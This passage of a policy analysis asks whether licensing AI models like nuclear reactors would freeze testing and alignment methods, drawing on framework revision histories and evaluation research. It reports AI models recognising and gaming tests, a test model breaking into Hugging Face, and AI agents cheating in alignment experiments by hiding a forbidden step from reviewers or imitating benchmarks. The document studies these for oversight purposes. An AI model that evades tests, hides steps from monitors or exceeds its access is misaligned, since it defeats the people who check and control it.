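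SB 53 and the EU code lack the features that held back reactor designs and methods. Neither requires permission before release or new approval for an update, and both let developers choose their own tests. The Sanders and Casar ban also has little in common with reactor licensing, since the NRC's process is meant to let a company build once it has shown that its plant is safe enough.

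## How quickly AI evaluation and alignment methods change

The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would both have officials write or approve methods for testing AI models. How much damage an outdated method could do depends partly on how soon a better one appears. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published and since rewritten rules for testing their own models. Their revisions suggest that a specific test procedure lasts about a year. Some of the changes weakened the rules, though, so improvements come less often than revisions.

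### What the tests measure

Many evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Reviews of leading benchmarks have found that many are poor tests of real-world ability or easy to manipulate. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise safety testing for relying on static benchmarks, outside annotators and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They would rather measure "uplift", how much more harm a person can do with the model than without it.

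A model's benchmark score can differ a lot from the uplift it provides. If a model answers 90 percent of a set of biology questions correctly, but a novice with a search engine could find the same answers, the uplift is close to zero. A model that scores 60 percent could be more dangerous if it is good at helping novices past the step where they usually get stuck. Measuring uplift takes trials with human participants, which are slower and more expensive than running a benchmark. Vaccaro and colleagues make a proposal and do not report results.

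Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the cap on an AI agent's computing power during a test changes its measured capability and how fast frontier AI appears to improve. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year of testing under its own policy, it found that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. A developer that wants a low score on a test of dangerous capability can get one by making less effort, so a rule that names only the test is incomplete unless it also specifies the effort required.

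Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, argued in early 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected. It quoted that year's International AI Safety Report, which warned that companies were deploying models "faster than their risks can be evaluated". Developers have not become much more confident since. In October 2024 Anthropic said the science of evaluations was too immature for it to predict how large a safety margin it needed, and in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) it still could not specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a risk threshold.

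### When a test stops separating models

Developers often try to rule out a dangerous capability by testing models on an easier version of a harmful task. A model that fails the easier version presumably cannot do the real task. Once models start passing, the test is much less informative, because passing does not show that a model can do the real task. Testers then need a harder test or a different kind of evidence.

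OpenAI's cybersecurity scale nearly ran out of levels in this way. OpenAI (2023) introduced its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is too dangerous to release, on 18 December 2023. In August 2026, after tests and expert assessments of a coming model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical, the highest level for cyber capability. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached the High level. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra 32 months after the framework first appeared and 16 months after its only revision.

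Anthropic had similar trouble with its threshold for models that can automate AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged in the model's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) that this possibility was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for each new frontier model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, so that it would not depend on those assessments alone.

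The definition of the threshold has been just as unsettled. Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. The July revision excluded cases where AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it enough that the overall pace stays the same. Under a licence, a decision like that could determine whether a company may release a model.

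Some early thresholds were too strict. In 2023 Anthropic planned to strengthen its safeguards automatically if a model became able to replicate and adapt on its own. A year later it concluded that the level of ability it had first chosen did not justify the stronger safeguards, and it changed its policy so that reaching the threshold only prompted more testing.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

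A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its own standard on misaligned models, partly because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it began studying whether models can conceal their capabilities or evade safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

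Even a large number of tests can be much less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 uses. Testers who run 3,000 realistic trials have a 95 percent chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. If the model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, only 300 trials can reveal the misbehaviour, and the chance falls to 26 percent. The testers would need about 30,000 trials to restore the 95 percent chance, and they may have no way of knowing that they need more.

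Test results can mislead developers about which precautions to take, even when a model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. During testing in the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

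OpenAI changed its methods within weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI now requires these detectors whenever a model at Sol's level or above uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A rule written in June 2026 to match OpenAI's practice at the time would have omitted this protection.

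### AI agents that do alignment research

Alignment methods may soon change even faster, at least for faults that researchers can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten known faults in small open models (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters). The faults included deception, sycophancy, and vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

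Five agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each fault. Each agent read the existing research, chose a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and an evaluator scored the model. The agents could read each other's results and repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or to train on the test questions.

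The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

If a model started at 40 percent and reached 70, the method had closed half the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each fault using a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another would score 30 percent, rather than the 50 percent an ordinary average would give. A single benchmark with no improvement would bring the method's score to zero.

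The best methods also beat the untrained model for all ten faults on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They reduced the fault in almost every simulated conversation test and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. If a regulation named a single benchmark, developers could optimise for it and pass without making their models safer.

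Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, for ideas on seven of the ten faults. Each researcher could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers 20 percent. The comparison was uneven, however, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

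Cost may matter more than who won. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the processors that train the models. The researchers received $150 an hour, so eight hours of work on a single idea costs $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

These were small models, and a method for a frontier model would need more testing, but there is some early evidence that the approach scales. In week-long runs, teams of 12 agents reduced all ten faults at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Another agent trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples, and the model's scores on the ten faults came close to those of the released version. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, nine agents working on a different training problem recovered 97 percent of the performance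 gap in 800 agent-hours, for about $18,000.

If this continues, developers could find a better fix for a known fault in days and spend most of their time checking that it works. They would need to check carefully, because Chen and colleagues detected cheating by AI agents in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, which they excluded. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the reviewer. A regulator that accepted a company's own benchmark results could be misled by any of these tricks, whether a person or an AI agent used them.

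### Judging methods without a score

Benchmarks make it fairly easy to tell whether a method reduces sycophancy, but it is much harder to judge research on dangers no one has yet learned to measure, such as how a future model might deceive its developers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models can at least predict which research proposals experts prefer.

Baig and colleagues had a model write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, which ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was highly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimated that another expert would pick the same proposal as that researcher 77 percent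 of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time, or in about 55 pairs, compared with the 46 expected from guessing. No other model did clearly better than chance.

For a regulator, the disagreement among the experts is the more worrying result. Before discussion, they agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance, when all their judgements were counted and not just the confident ones. The 77 percent applies only to the clearest cases. Even with good researchers reviewing new methods, an agency's decision might therefore depend on who reviewed the application. The study probably overstates this problem, since the researchers judged short proposals and an agency would normally see experimental results as well. But it suggests that approval based on expert judgement needs more than one reviewer and time for them to debate.

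*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce a convincing case for a model's safety that contains a critical error, even if none of the AI agents is trying to deceive anyone. Alignment research includes many vague tasks that people cannot easily check, and errors in those tasks could be systematic, so that neither the human researchers nor the agents notice them. The developer would then release a dangerous model believing it was safe.

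Chen and colleagues' study does not refute this argument, because they chose faults that benchmarks can measure. Together with TASTE, it suggests that alignment methods will change at two speeds. Treatments for measurable faults could improve very quickly, and a regulator could check them with hidden tests. For faults that are hard to measure, there may be a great many proposed methods that nobody can rank reliably.

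### How often developers rewrite their rules

Revisions to the companies' safety frameworks are a rough measure of how quickly methods change. The table lists each version through July 2026 with its main changes. OpenAI announced another revision in August.

| Version | Date | Days since last version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 | 19 Sep 2023 | – | First version |
| Anthropic 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | 392 | Replaced preset tests with a general case for safety; made safeguard rules less prescriptive; allowed six months between full assessments instead of three |
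| Anthropic 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | 167 | Added a weapons threshold; split the AI research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| Anthropic 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Stopped requiring security against sophisticated insiders |
| Anthropic 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | 286 | Made its commitment to pause depend on competitors; added risk reports and public safety goals |
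| Anthropic 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | 37 | Clarified the AI research threshold |
| Anthropic 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | 27 | Let its oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| Anthropic 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| Anthropic 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | 43 | Revised the AI research threshold; let fewer staff see unredacted reports; required disclosure of redactions |
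| OpenAI 1 | 18 Dec 2023 | – | First version |
| OpenAI 2 | 15 Apr 2025 | 484 | Dropped the low and medium risk levels and the persuasion category; added research categories; allowed adjustments if rivals lack safeguards |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – | First version |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 | 4 Feb 2025 | 263 | Added techniques for dealing with deceptive models |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | 22 Sep 2025 | 230 | Sharpened its definitions of critical capabilities; described a fuller risk assessment |
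| Google DeepMind 3.1 | 17 Apr 2026 | 207 | Added "tracked" capability levels; raised its security standard for misuse risks |

The median of the 12 intervals is 187 days, or about six months. Anthropic's median is only 43.5 days, but several of its revisions were small. If we count only changes in the first version number, there are five intervals, with a median of 392 days, or 13 months. Even that median is a little low because it excludes versions still in force. OpenAI's second version had lasted 16 months when the company announced plans to revise it.

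Specific methods that companies wrote down and later dropped are a better guide to the pace of change than framework versions, because a framework and the tests under it can change independently. Anthropic's preset evaluations, its rule on how much computing power to spend on drawing out a model's abilities, and its sixfold safety buffer all lasted 13 months. OpenAI's low and medium risk levels and its persuasion category lasted 16 months. Anthropic split its first AI research threshold after less than six months. A reasonable estimate is that a specific AI test procedure or threshold now lasts about a year, with a range of roughly six to 16 months. This estimate is based on a few cases at two companies and leaves out procedures that nobody has dropped yet.

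Anthropic's first year under its 2023 policy also shows how a written rule can hinder better testing. The policy called for tests every three months, and Anthropic found that this made its teams run frequent tests instead of improving them, a small search slowdown that the company had imposed on itself. It once finished its evaluations three days late because staff were refining them. It also replaced some placeholder tasks with ones it considered better, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Anthropic reported these lapses and changed the policy. If the same rules had been licence conditions, staff would have had a reason to keep the worse tests.

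Legal documents are already becoming outdated in this way. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework, based on its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices meet California and EU law. Less than three months later, the company announced that it needed an approach that went beyond the Preparedness Framework.

### Improvement and loosening

A developer can revise a rule because it has learned something or because the rule has become inconvenient. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a company with no competitors would have made the same change.

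Anthropic moved away from preset tests, arguing in 2024 that they could miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. The new rule required the company to make a positive case that a model was well below each threshold. This approach is more flexible but relies more on the company's own judgement.

Anthropic's argument for changing its pause commitment may be a good one, but it is about competition rather than better safety methods. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version of the policy, Anthropic would stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level. Version 3.0 limited its firm commitments to delay to cases in which Anthropic had a clear lead or all its competitors had strong safeguards. Anthropic argued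 that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. Version 3.0 also made a real improvement by adding detailed risk reports, with plans for outside review.

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework also drew mixed reviews. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", and that some experts were concerned about the changes while others praised the clearer categories. According to AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the new version also let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, and better on the risk of misaligned models inside the company.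 But it objected that the framework was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

Some changes are hard to classify. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it thought the risk did not meet its framework's definition of severe harm. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another critical review, rejected this, noting that the old Critical level had described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025 because it thought the relevant dangers did not depend on them. Eleven months later, Google DeepMind raised its own security standard by adding measures against insider threats, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. A regulator copying the industry's best practice would have had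 to decide which company was right.

### What has stayed the same

Although the frameworks have been revised, they have kept a common structure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared the first three in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three companies used tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities, generally during training, before deployment and after deployment. In a later edition, METR counted twelve developers with such policies, including Amazon and xAI, and found that all of them set capability thresholds at which a model would need stronger protection.

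The thresholds themselves keep changing, but the duty to have them has lasted since 2023 and could probably go into law without much risk. The same is true of duties to test before and after release, to put as much effort into testing as a real attacker would, and to keep model weights secure. Anthropic has had an officer responsible for its policy since the first version and publishes a log of every change. These duties have survived because they leave the choice of test open.

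Companies' promises to halt development or deployment under certain conditions have been much less stable. METR found them in all three early frameworks, but Anthropic has since made its main commitment conditional and OpenAI has given itself room to adjust. A legislator who wants a duty to halt therefore can't simply copy what companies already promise. Competition makes it hard for one company to keep such a promise alone, which is more a reason to require it by law than to leave it out.

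Outside review is newer, and its form is still unsettled. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documents, or safety cases, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said it expected its first guidelines to evolve. In November, it let METR and three other organisations begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). A law could reasonably require a safety case and an outside reviewer now, but it is too early to fix what the safety case must contain.

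## Whether an AI licence would freeze today's methods

Officials could license AI models without fixing what a safety case must contain. Critics expect them to fix it anyway, and their argument has four premises:

1. Methods for testing and aligning AI models are immature.
2. An agency that grants licences has to name some test for applicants to pass.
3. Officials are slow to replace a test once they have named it.
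4. Developers then work to the named test and stop looking for better ones.

If all four hold, a licence would cause a method freeze and then a search slowdown. A design freeze needs a separate argument, because a company can keep changing its models while officials use the same test.

### Immature methods

The claim that methods are immature is the easiest to accept, since specific test procedures last only about a year and experts often disagree about which research is promising. Some supporters of strict rules accept it too. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026) that companies trying to build superintelligence should have to prove that it is safe and benefits people. But he added that it is hard to define exactly what "safe" means for AI, though fairly easy for an aircraft.

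Some parts of safety practice are much more mature than others. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from nuclear power, aviation and other high-risk industries. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75 percent for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who audits them, but only 39 percent for risk analysis and evaluation. An agency could therefore demand a good deal from applicants on governance today without choosing among unsettled tests.

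The immaturity of AI safety methods is also a weak reason to require nothing, since a regulator can make up for poor knowledge with pessimistic assumptions, as the Atomic Energy Commission did for emergency reactor cooling. Engineers could multiply decay heat by 1.2 and know that they had erred on the safe side. An AI agency would find this harder, because nobody has a similar multiplier for the chance that a model is deceiving its testers.

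### Naming a test

Like the NRC's legal test, an AI law could set a general standard without naming a method. But examiners need something to compare applications against, and applicants want to know in advance what will pass.

If officials leave the test unwritten, developers have to guess what it requires, as they do under the White House's arrangement. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the administration did not seem to know what safety standards it wanted. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), calls medicine-style pre-approval "deeply flawed", but thinks it would at least make officials decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Leaving the test unwritten avoids freezing it, but also prevents outsiders from criticising or improving it.

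The threat of lawsuits would also push an agency towards written tests, because officials who expect to defend a refusal in court have a reason to rely on a published score rather than their own judgement. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which examines how companies might challenge an AI licence in court, concludes that due process requires the government to define clearly when developers gain a legal interest in their models. Politico notes that if courts treat models partly as speech, requiring approval before release could also count as prior restraint, which the First Amendment forbids.

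However, an AI agency could name an acceptable test in guidance without making it compulsory, as the NRC often does, and let developers justify using other tests. The critics' premise therefore holds only in a weaker form.

A law without a licence would have the same problem, because it must still define which models it covers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules based on a model characteristic such as training compute may quickly go out of date. Tech Policy Press' *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* makes a similar complaint about the fixed definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires a licence.

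### How long an outdated test would last

Laws tend to stay in force unless they contain an expiry date, according to Lawfare. A simple calculation, meant as an illustration rather than a forecast, shows how much this could matter for a named test.

Suppose a test stays sound for L months after officials adopt it. Then it stops being adequate, and officials take R months to put a sound replacement in force. Each cycle lasts L + R months and the rule is out of date for R of them, so the share of time it is out of date is

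R / (L + R).

If a test lasts 12 months and the agency works at the pace of Part 53, which took 86 months from the act of Congress to the final rule, the agency's work takes up 86 of the 98 months, or 88 percent. If officials can update guidance in three months, their work takes up 3 of 15 months, or 20 percent. The three months is an assumption, and the NRC has not kept up that pace.

Part 53 is a harsh comparison because it is a whole licensing system rather than a single test. The NRC's change to the 102 percent power assumption is a closer comparison because it altered one number. That change took about 21 months from the staff's plan to the new rule taking effect. The table shows the share of time a rule would be out of date at each pace.

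| How long a test stays sound (L) | Replaced in 3 months | Replaced in 21 months | Replaced in 86 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 78% | 93% |
| 12 months | 20% | 64% | 88% |
| 16 months | 16% | 57% | 84% |
| 48 months | 6% | 30% | 64% |

The first three rows cover the range for specific AI tests and thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI have dropped or replaced. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) offers a rough check on that range. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but most of a framework survives each revision, so counting every new version as a full replacement would make L far too short. When Anthropic replaced version 3.0 of its main policy with version 3.1 after 37 days, only five of 61 commitments changed materially. At that rate, the average commitment would last about 12 revisions, or 15 months.

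The last row allows for revisions that were not improvements. Zhu traced commitments through twelve revisions of company frameworks and found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. (The figure is approximate, because an AI model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently.) An agency that failed to copy those changes would not necessarily have a worse rule. If only one change in four is an improvement, a rule based on a 12-month test might go 48 months before it missed one. That estimate is probably too long, because companies were right to drop some of the commitments.

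A slow agency does badly whichever row is right. A rule that takes 86 months to replace is out of date most of the time, even if a test lasts four years. Guidance that takes three months to replace is out of date at most a third of the time in any row.

The formula makes slow rulemaking look better than it is, because it assumes that the new test is sound when it takes effect, even though officials have to choose it earlier. The NRC published its Part 53 proposal nearly 17 months before the final rule. If an agency chose a test with a 12-month life for a proposal like that, the test would be out of date before anyone had to use it, unless the agency replaced it after the public comments.

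Somebody also has to ask for the change, as Comanche Peak's owner did for the 102 percent figure. AI companies would soon complain about a test that blocked safe models. Tests that dangerous models could pass would probably last longest, because companies would have little reason to complain about them.

Requirements can also grow without any change to the written rules. According to the James Madison Institute, China designed its algorithm registry as a light requirement that applied after a product's release. Regulators later began withholding approval until a model's safety and ideology satisfied them. This is a good example of a regulatory ratchet but not of a method freeze, because the regulators evidently changed what they asked for.

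### Working to the named test

Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark runs and Anthropic's first year under its own policy both provide good evidence for this premise. An AI company with a fixed safety budget would spend first on whatever would get it a licence.

A company with weak safety practices would improve even if it did only what a licence required. Stelling and colleagues gave the median framework 18 percent and the best one, Anthropic's, 34 percent. If an agency set a standard equivalent to 30 percent, a company at the median would have to do much more than it does now. The drawback would be that the agency would give a leading company like Anthropic no credit for going further.

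Developers also have reasons to improve that have nothing to do with a licence. *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (Bhardwaj, October 2026) argues that AI companies increasingly see themselves as hostages of one another, since one reckless firm can push the rest into following it. Bhardwaj wants them to regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did, though he also regards government rules as essential. The work of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows that an industry can keep looking for better practice under a licence, but at Peach Bottom the NRC's shutdown order backed INPO.

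### What would carry over from reactor licensing

A licence to release a model would cover one version of it, just as the NRC's certificate covered one version of NuScale's reactor. Reactor companies want approvals that last for decades because a plant takes decades to earn back its cost. AI companies often develop a model in months, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), so they have little use for a 40-year certificate. Licensing is therefore unlikely to freeze model designs as it does reactor designs unless officials require full approval for every update.

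Frequent replacement of models would also help an agency improve its tests. It could apply a new test to the next model, which would arrive soon, so it would have less need to impose backfits. Openly released models would be an exception, because people can keep using them after the tests change.

Writing methods into binding rules would freeze them in AI licensing just as it did at the NRC, and could do more damage. Zirconium reacted with steam in the same way in 2000 as in 1974, so a pessimistic cooling calculation stayed pessimistic. But a test of an AI's dangerous capabilities tends to become too strict as models start to pass the easier task it uses as a substitute for the dangerous one, while a test of behaviour tends to become too lenient as developers train models towards it.

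However, AI tests are much easier to try out than the NRC's cooling calculations were. An AI tester can run a new evaluation alongside the old one on the model under review and compare the results. This works less well for very rare behaviour, which takes many trials to find, and for trials with human participants. But for most tests, the evidence needed to replace a method could arrive in weeks.

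Requiring approval for every change could make models less safe in ordinary use. Suppose a developer can fix a newly discovered jailbreak in two days, but approval takes another 30. The flawed version stays in use for 32 days instead of two. Londoño notes that when Anthropic brought back Fable 5 after the export controls, it added guardrails that switched users to weaker models more often. A developer that needed permission for each such adjustment would probably make fewer of them.

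Copying section 50.59, the NRC's rule for minor changes, would not solve this. When engineers replace a valve, they can often rule out a malfunction with a new result. Nobody can do this for a retrained model, because its behaviour may change in ways its developer did not expect, so nearly every retraining would need approval, including retraining meant to make the model safer.

Fees would matter much less than they do for reactor start-ups. If a review took 10,000 staff hours at the NRC's full rate of $296 an hour, it would cost about $3 million, or 0.06 percent of a year's revenue for a company that earns $5 billion, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a very large developer. Delay would cost more. If the new model would raise that company's revenue by 10 percent, each month of delay would cost it about $42 million in sales. A release licence also comes after the developer has paid for training,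 so it resembles the operating licence in the NRC's two-step process, the stage at which delays were most expensive.

Only a few companies would need such a licence. Examiners could get to know each company's methods well, which should make new methods easier to judge. But few applicants would propose new methods, and the largest would strongly influence which test the agency accepted. Like Oklo, a start-up at the frontier would have no close precedents and would have to pay for rounds of questions.

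Formal hearings would be a poor way to choose tests. The hearings on emergency cooling lasted about 18 months, which is longer than a typical AI test stays valid. A short period for written objections could still help, because outsiders may know of a fault that neither the agency nor the developer wants to raise.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

A utility can't earn anything from a reactor until it has permission to run it, but an AI company can use a trained model internally without releasing it. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from this internal use. She thinks extra barriers to release would do nothing about those risks and would make the public and independent experts wait longer for access to a company's most advanced models.

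A release licence could slow the search for better methods outside the companies while hardly affecting it inside them. Company researchers could try any test or alignment method on an unlicensed model, which no reactor designer could do with an unlicensed plant. Outside researchers would get each model later, and by then the company might be working on its successor.

Congress could close this gap by covering internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would. But many safety experiments are internal uses of a model. If researchers had to wait for approval before each one, they would probably run fewer, so an agency would have to treat research differently from ordinary work.

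### The fear of an indefinite pause

Some critics worry more that rules will stop AI development altogether than that they will freeze its tests. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger presents nuclear power as a precedent. He argues that the NRC kept tightening its requirements until new plants were uneconomic, and that countries still building reactors use designs from before 1970. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, for example, is based on one that ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1965 to 1969.

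Heninger blames regulation too much, since weak demand and the early lead of light-water reactors also held back new designs. An American agency doesn't decide which reactors China builds, though Heninger thinks the agency's rules held back nuclear research worldwide.

Heninger thinks the United States did tolerably well with little new nuclear power and the world could do tolerably well without more advanced AI, so he does not treat the nuclear precedent as a warning. He is partly answering Matthew Barnett, who argued that an indefinite pause on AI would eventually fail without a worldwide police state. According to Heninger, Barnett accepts that a regulatory ratchet within existing institutions might produce a 50-year pause. If so, they disagree more about whether such a pause would be bad than about whether regulation could cause one.

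The chance that a licence becomes a pause depends largely on what applicants must show. If the law demanded proof that a model was safe, as Russell's wording suggests, no developer could supply it with today's methods. Developing better methods might require research on the models that the law had stopped. The reactor standard, reasonable assurance, is less demanding and lets an agency attach conditions where evidence is missing, as the NRC did at Kemmerer. Barnett's worry therefore applies much more strongly to a demand for proof than to licensing in general.

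A slow enough review would have the same effect as an impossible standard. The Center for Data Innovation points out that federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a review ended, whatever test the agency used. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, expects mandatory vetting to do little for security while harming innovation and competition. He could be right about a slow agency with poor tests, but a quick agency with good tests might well catch something a developer had missed.

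### Nuclear engineering without the licence

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, wants AI companies to adopt nuclear safety methods but rejects a general AI licence. Khlaaf (2023) explains in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* that nuclear regulators examine every component individually, down to the concrete, because small failures can combine into a catastrophe. She cites an example from outside the nuclear industry, a tiny software bug that led to the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States. She argues that AI companies can't credibly promise to prevent a future disaster while resisting rules on the harm their products already do.

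She objects that AI systems consist of ordinary hardware and software, so a broad licence would obstruct a great deal of other computing and leave the basic tools to "a privileged few". This was a fair criticism of the vague proposals of 2023. It applies less to recent bills that cover only the largest developers, although those bills could still favour established companies.

Methods borrowed from nuclear engineering could also add some rigidity. Examining each part suits a reactor, because engineers designed every part for a purpose. A neural network has billions of parameters, and nobody designed most of them for a separate purpose. A rule requiring component-by-component analysis would suit the data, hardware and ordinary software around a model, but it could commit developers to a method that doesn't fit the model itself.

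Khlaaf mentions that licensed nuclear operators have a legal duty to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". This duty would carry over to AI more easily. Like the NRC's radiation standard, it is open-ended, which makes costs hard to predict but also makes a licence less likely to freeze today's methods.

### Whether slower progress is worth some rigidity

Some people who want AI to advance more slowly may see licensing delays as a benefit. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies organised an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which drew more than 1,300 signatures (Scott 2026, *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Conley 2026, *'Hit the Brakes'*).

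Slower progress would also make slow rule changes matter less, because tests would stay sound for longer to the extent that they fail because models outgrow them. If a rule took 21 months to replace, it would be out of date 64 percent of the time if its test lasted 12 months, and 47 percent of the time if its test lasted 24 months.

But a licence could also slow safety research. Suppose models gain ten units of capability a year and safety methods improve enough to handle eight, so the gap grows by two. If a licence cut the growth in capability to eight units and the improvement in safety methods to four, the gap would grow by four, which is worse despite the slower progress. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI. The reactor record is discouraging, because prescribed calculations drew engineers' attention away from small leaks even while the industry grew slowly.

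A release licence is also an indirect way to slow capabilities, because companies could still train stronger models and use them internally. Lawmakers who want slower progress could limit training or automated AI research directly and leave developers free to change their safety methods.

### Whether a licence would create demand for better tests

According to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, nuclear licensing requires operators to show that they will control a plant's risks over its lifetime. Supporters of an AI licence can argue that a similar requirement would make developers invest in better evidence. On the earlier figures, a test that shortened a review by one month would be worth about $42 million to a large developer, enough to pay for a lot of research.

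Reactor owners responded to incentives of this kind, as Comanche Peak's flow meter and the realistic cooling models of the 1980s show. Demand for both depended on the NRC giving credit for better evidence.

The owners were also paying for evidence that let them do more. They had no similar reason to look for new ways fuel cladding could become brittle. Applicants for an AI licence would likewise spend money on tests that help a model pass the review, and much less on tests that might reveal a reason to refuse the licence. Someone else would probably have to fund that second kind of test.

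### Safety practice without a licence

Voluntary practice has improved less steadily than the critics' argument implies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that experts have refined the companies' frameworks extensively over two years. But Stelling and colleagues found that a company that adopted every good practice already in use at one of its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median company's score. Most companies were therefore neglecting measures that a competitor had shown to be feasible, even though no regulator was preventing them from adopting these. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks.

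These scores measure what companies promise in writing, which may differ from what they do. The criteria also come from industries with decades of practice, so low scores for a young industry are not surprising. The scores still show that good methods don't spread by themselves.

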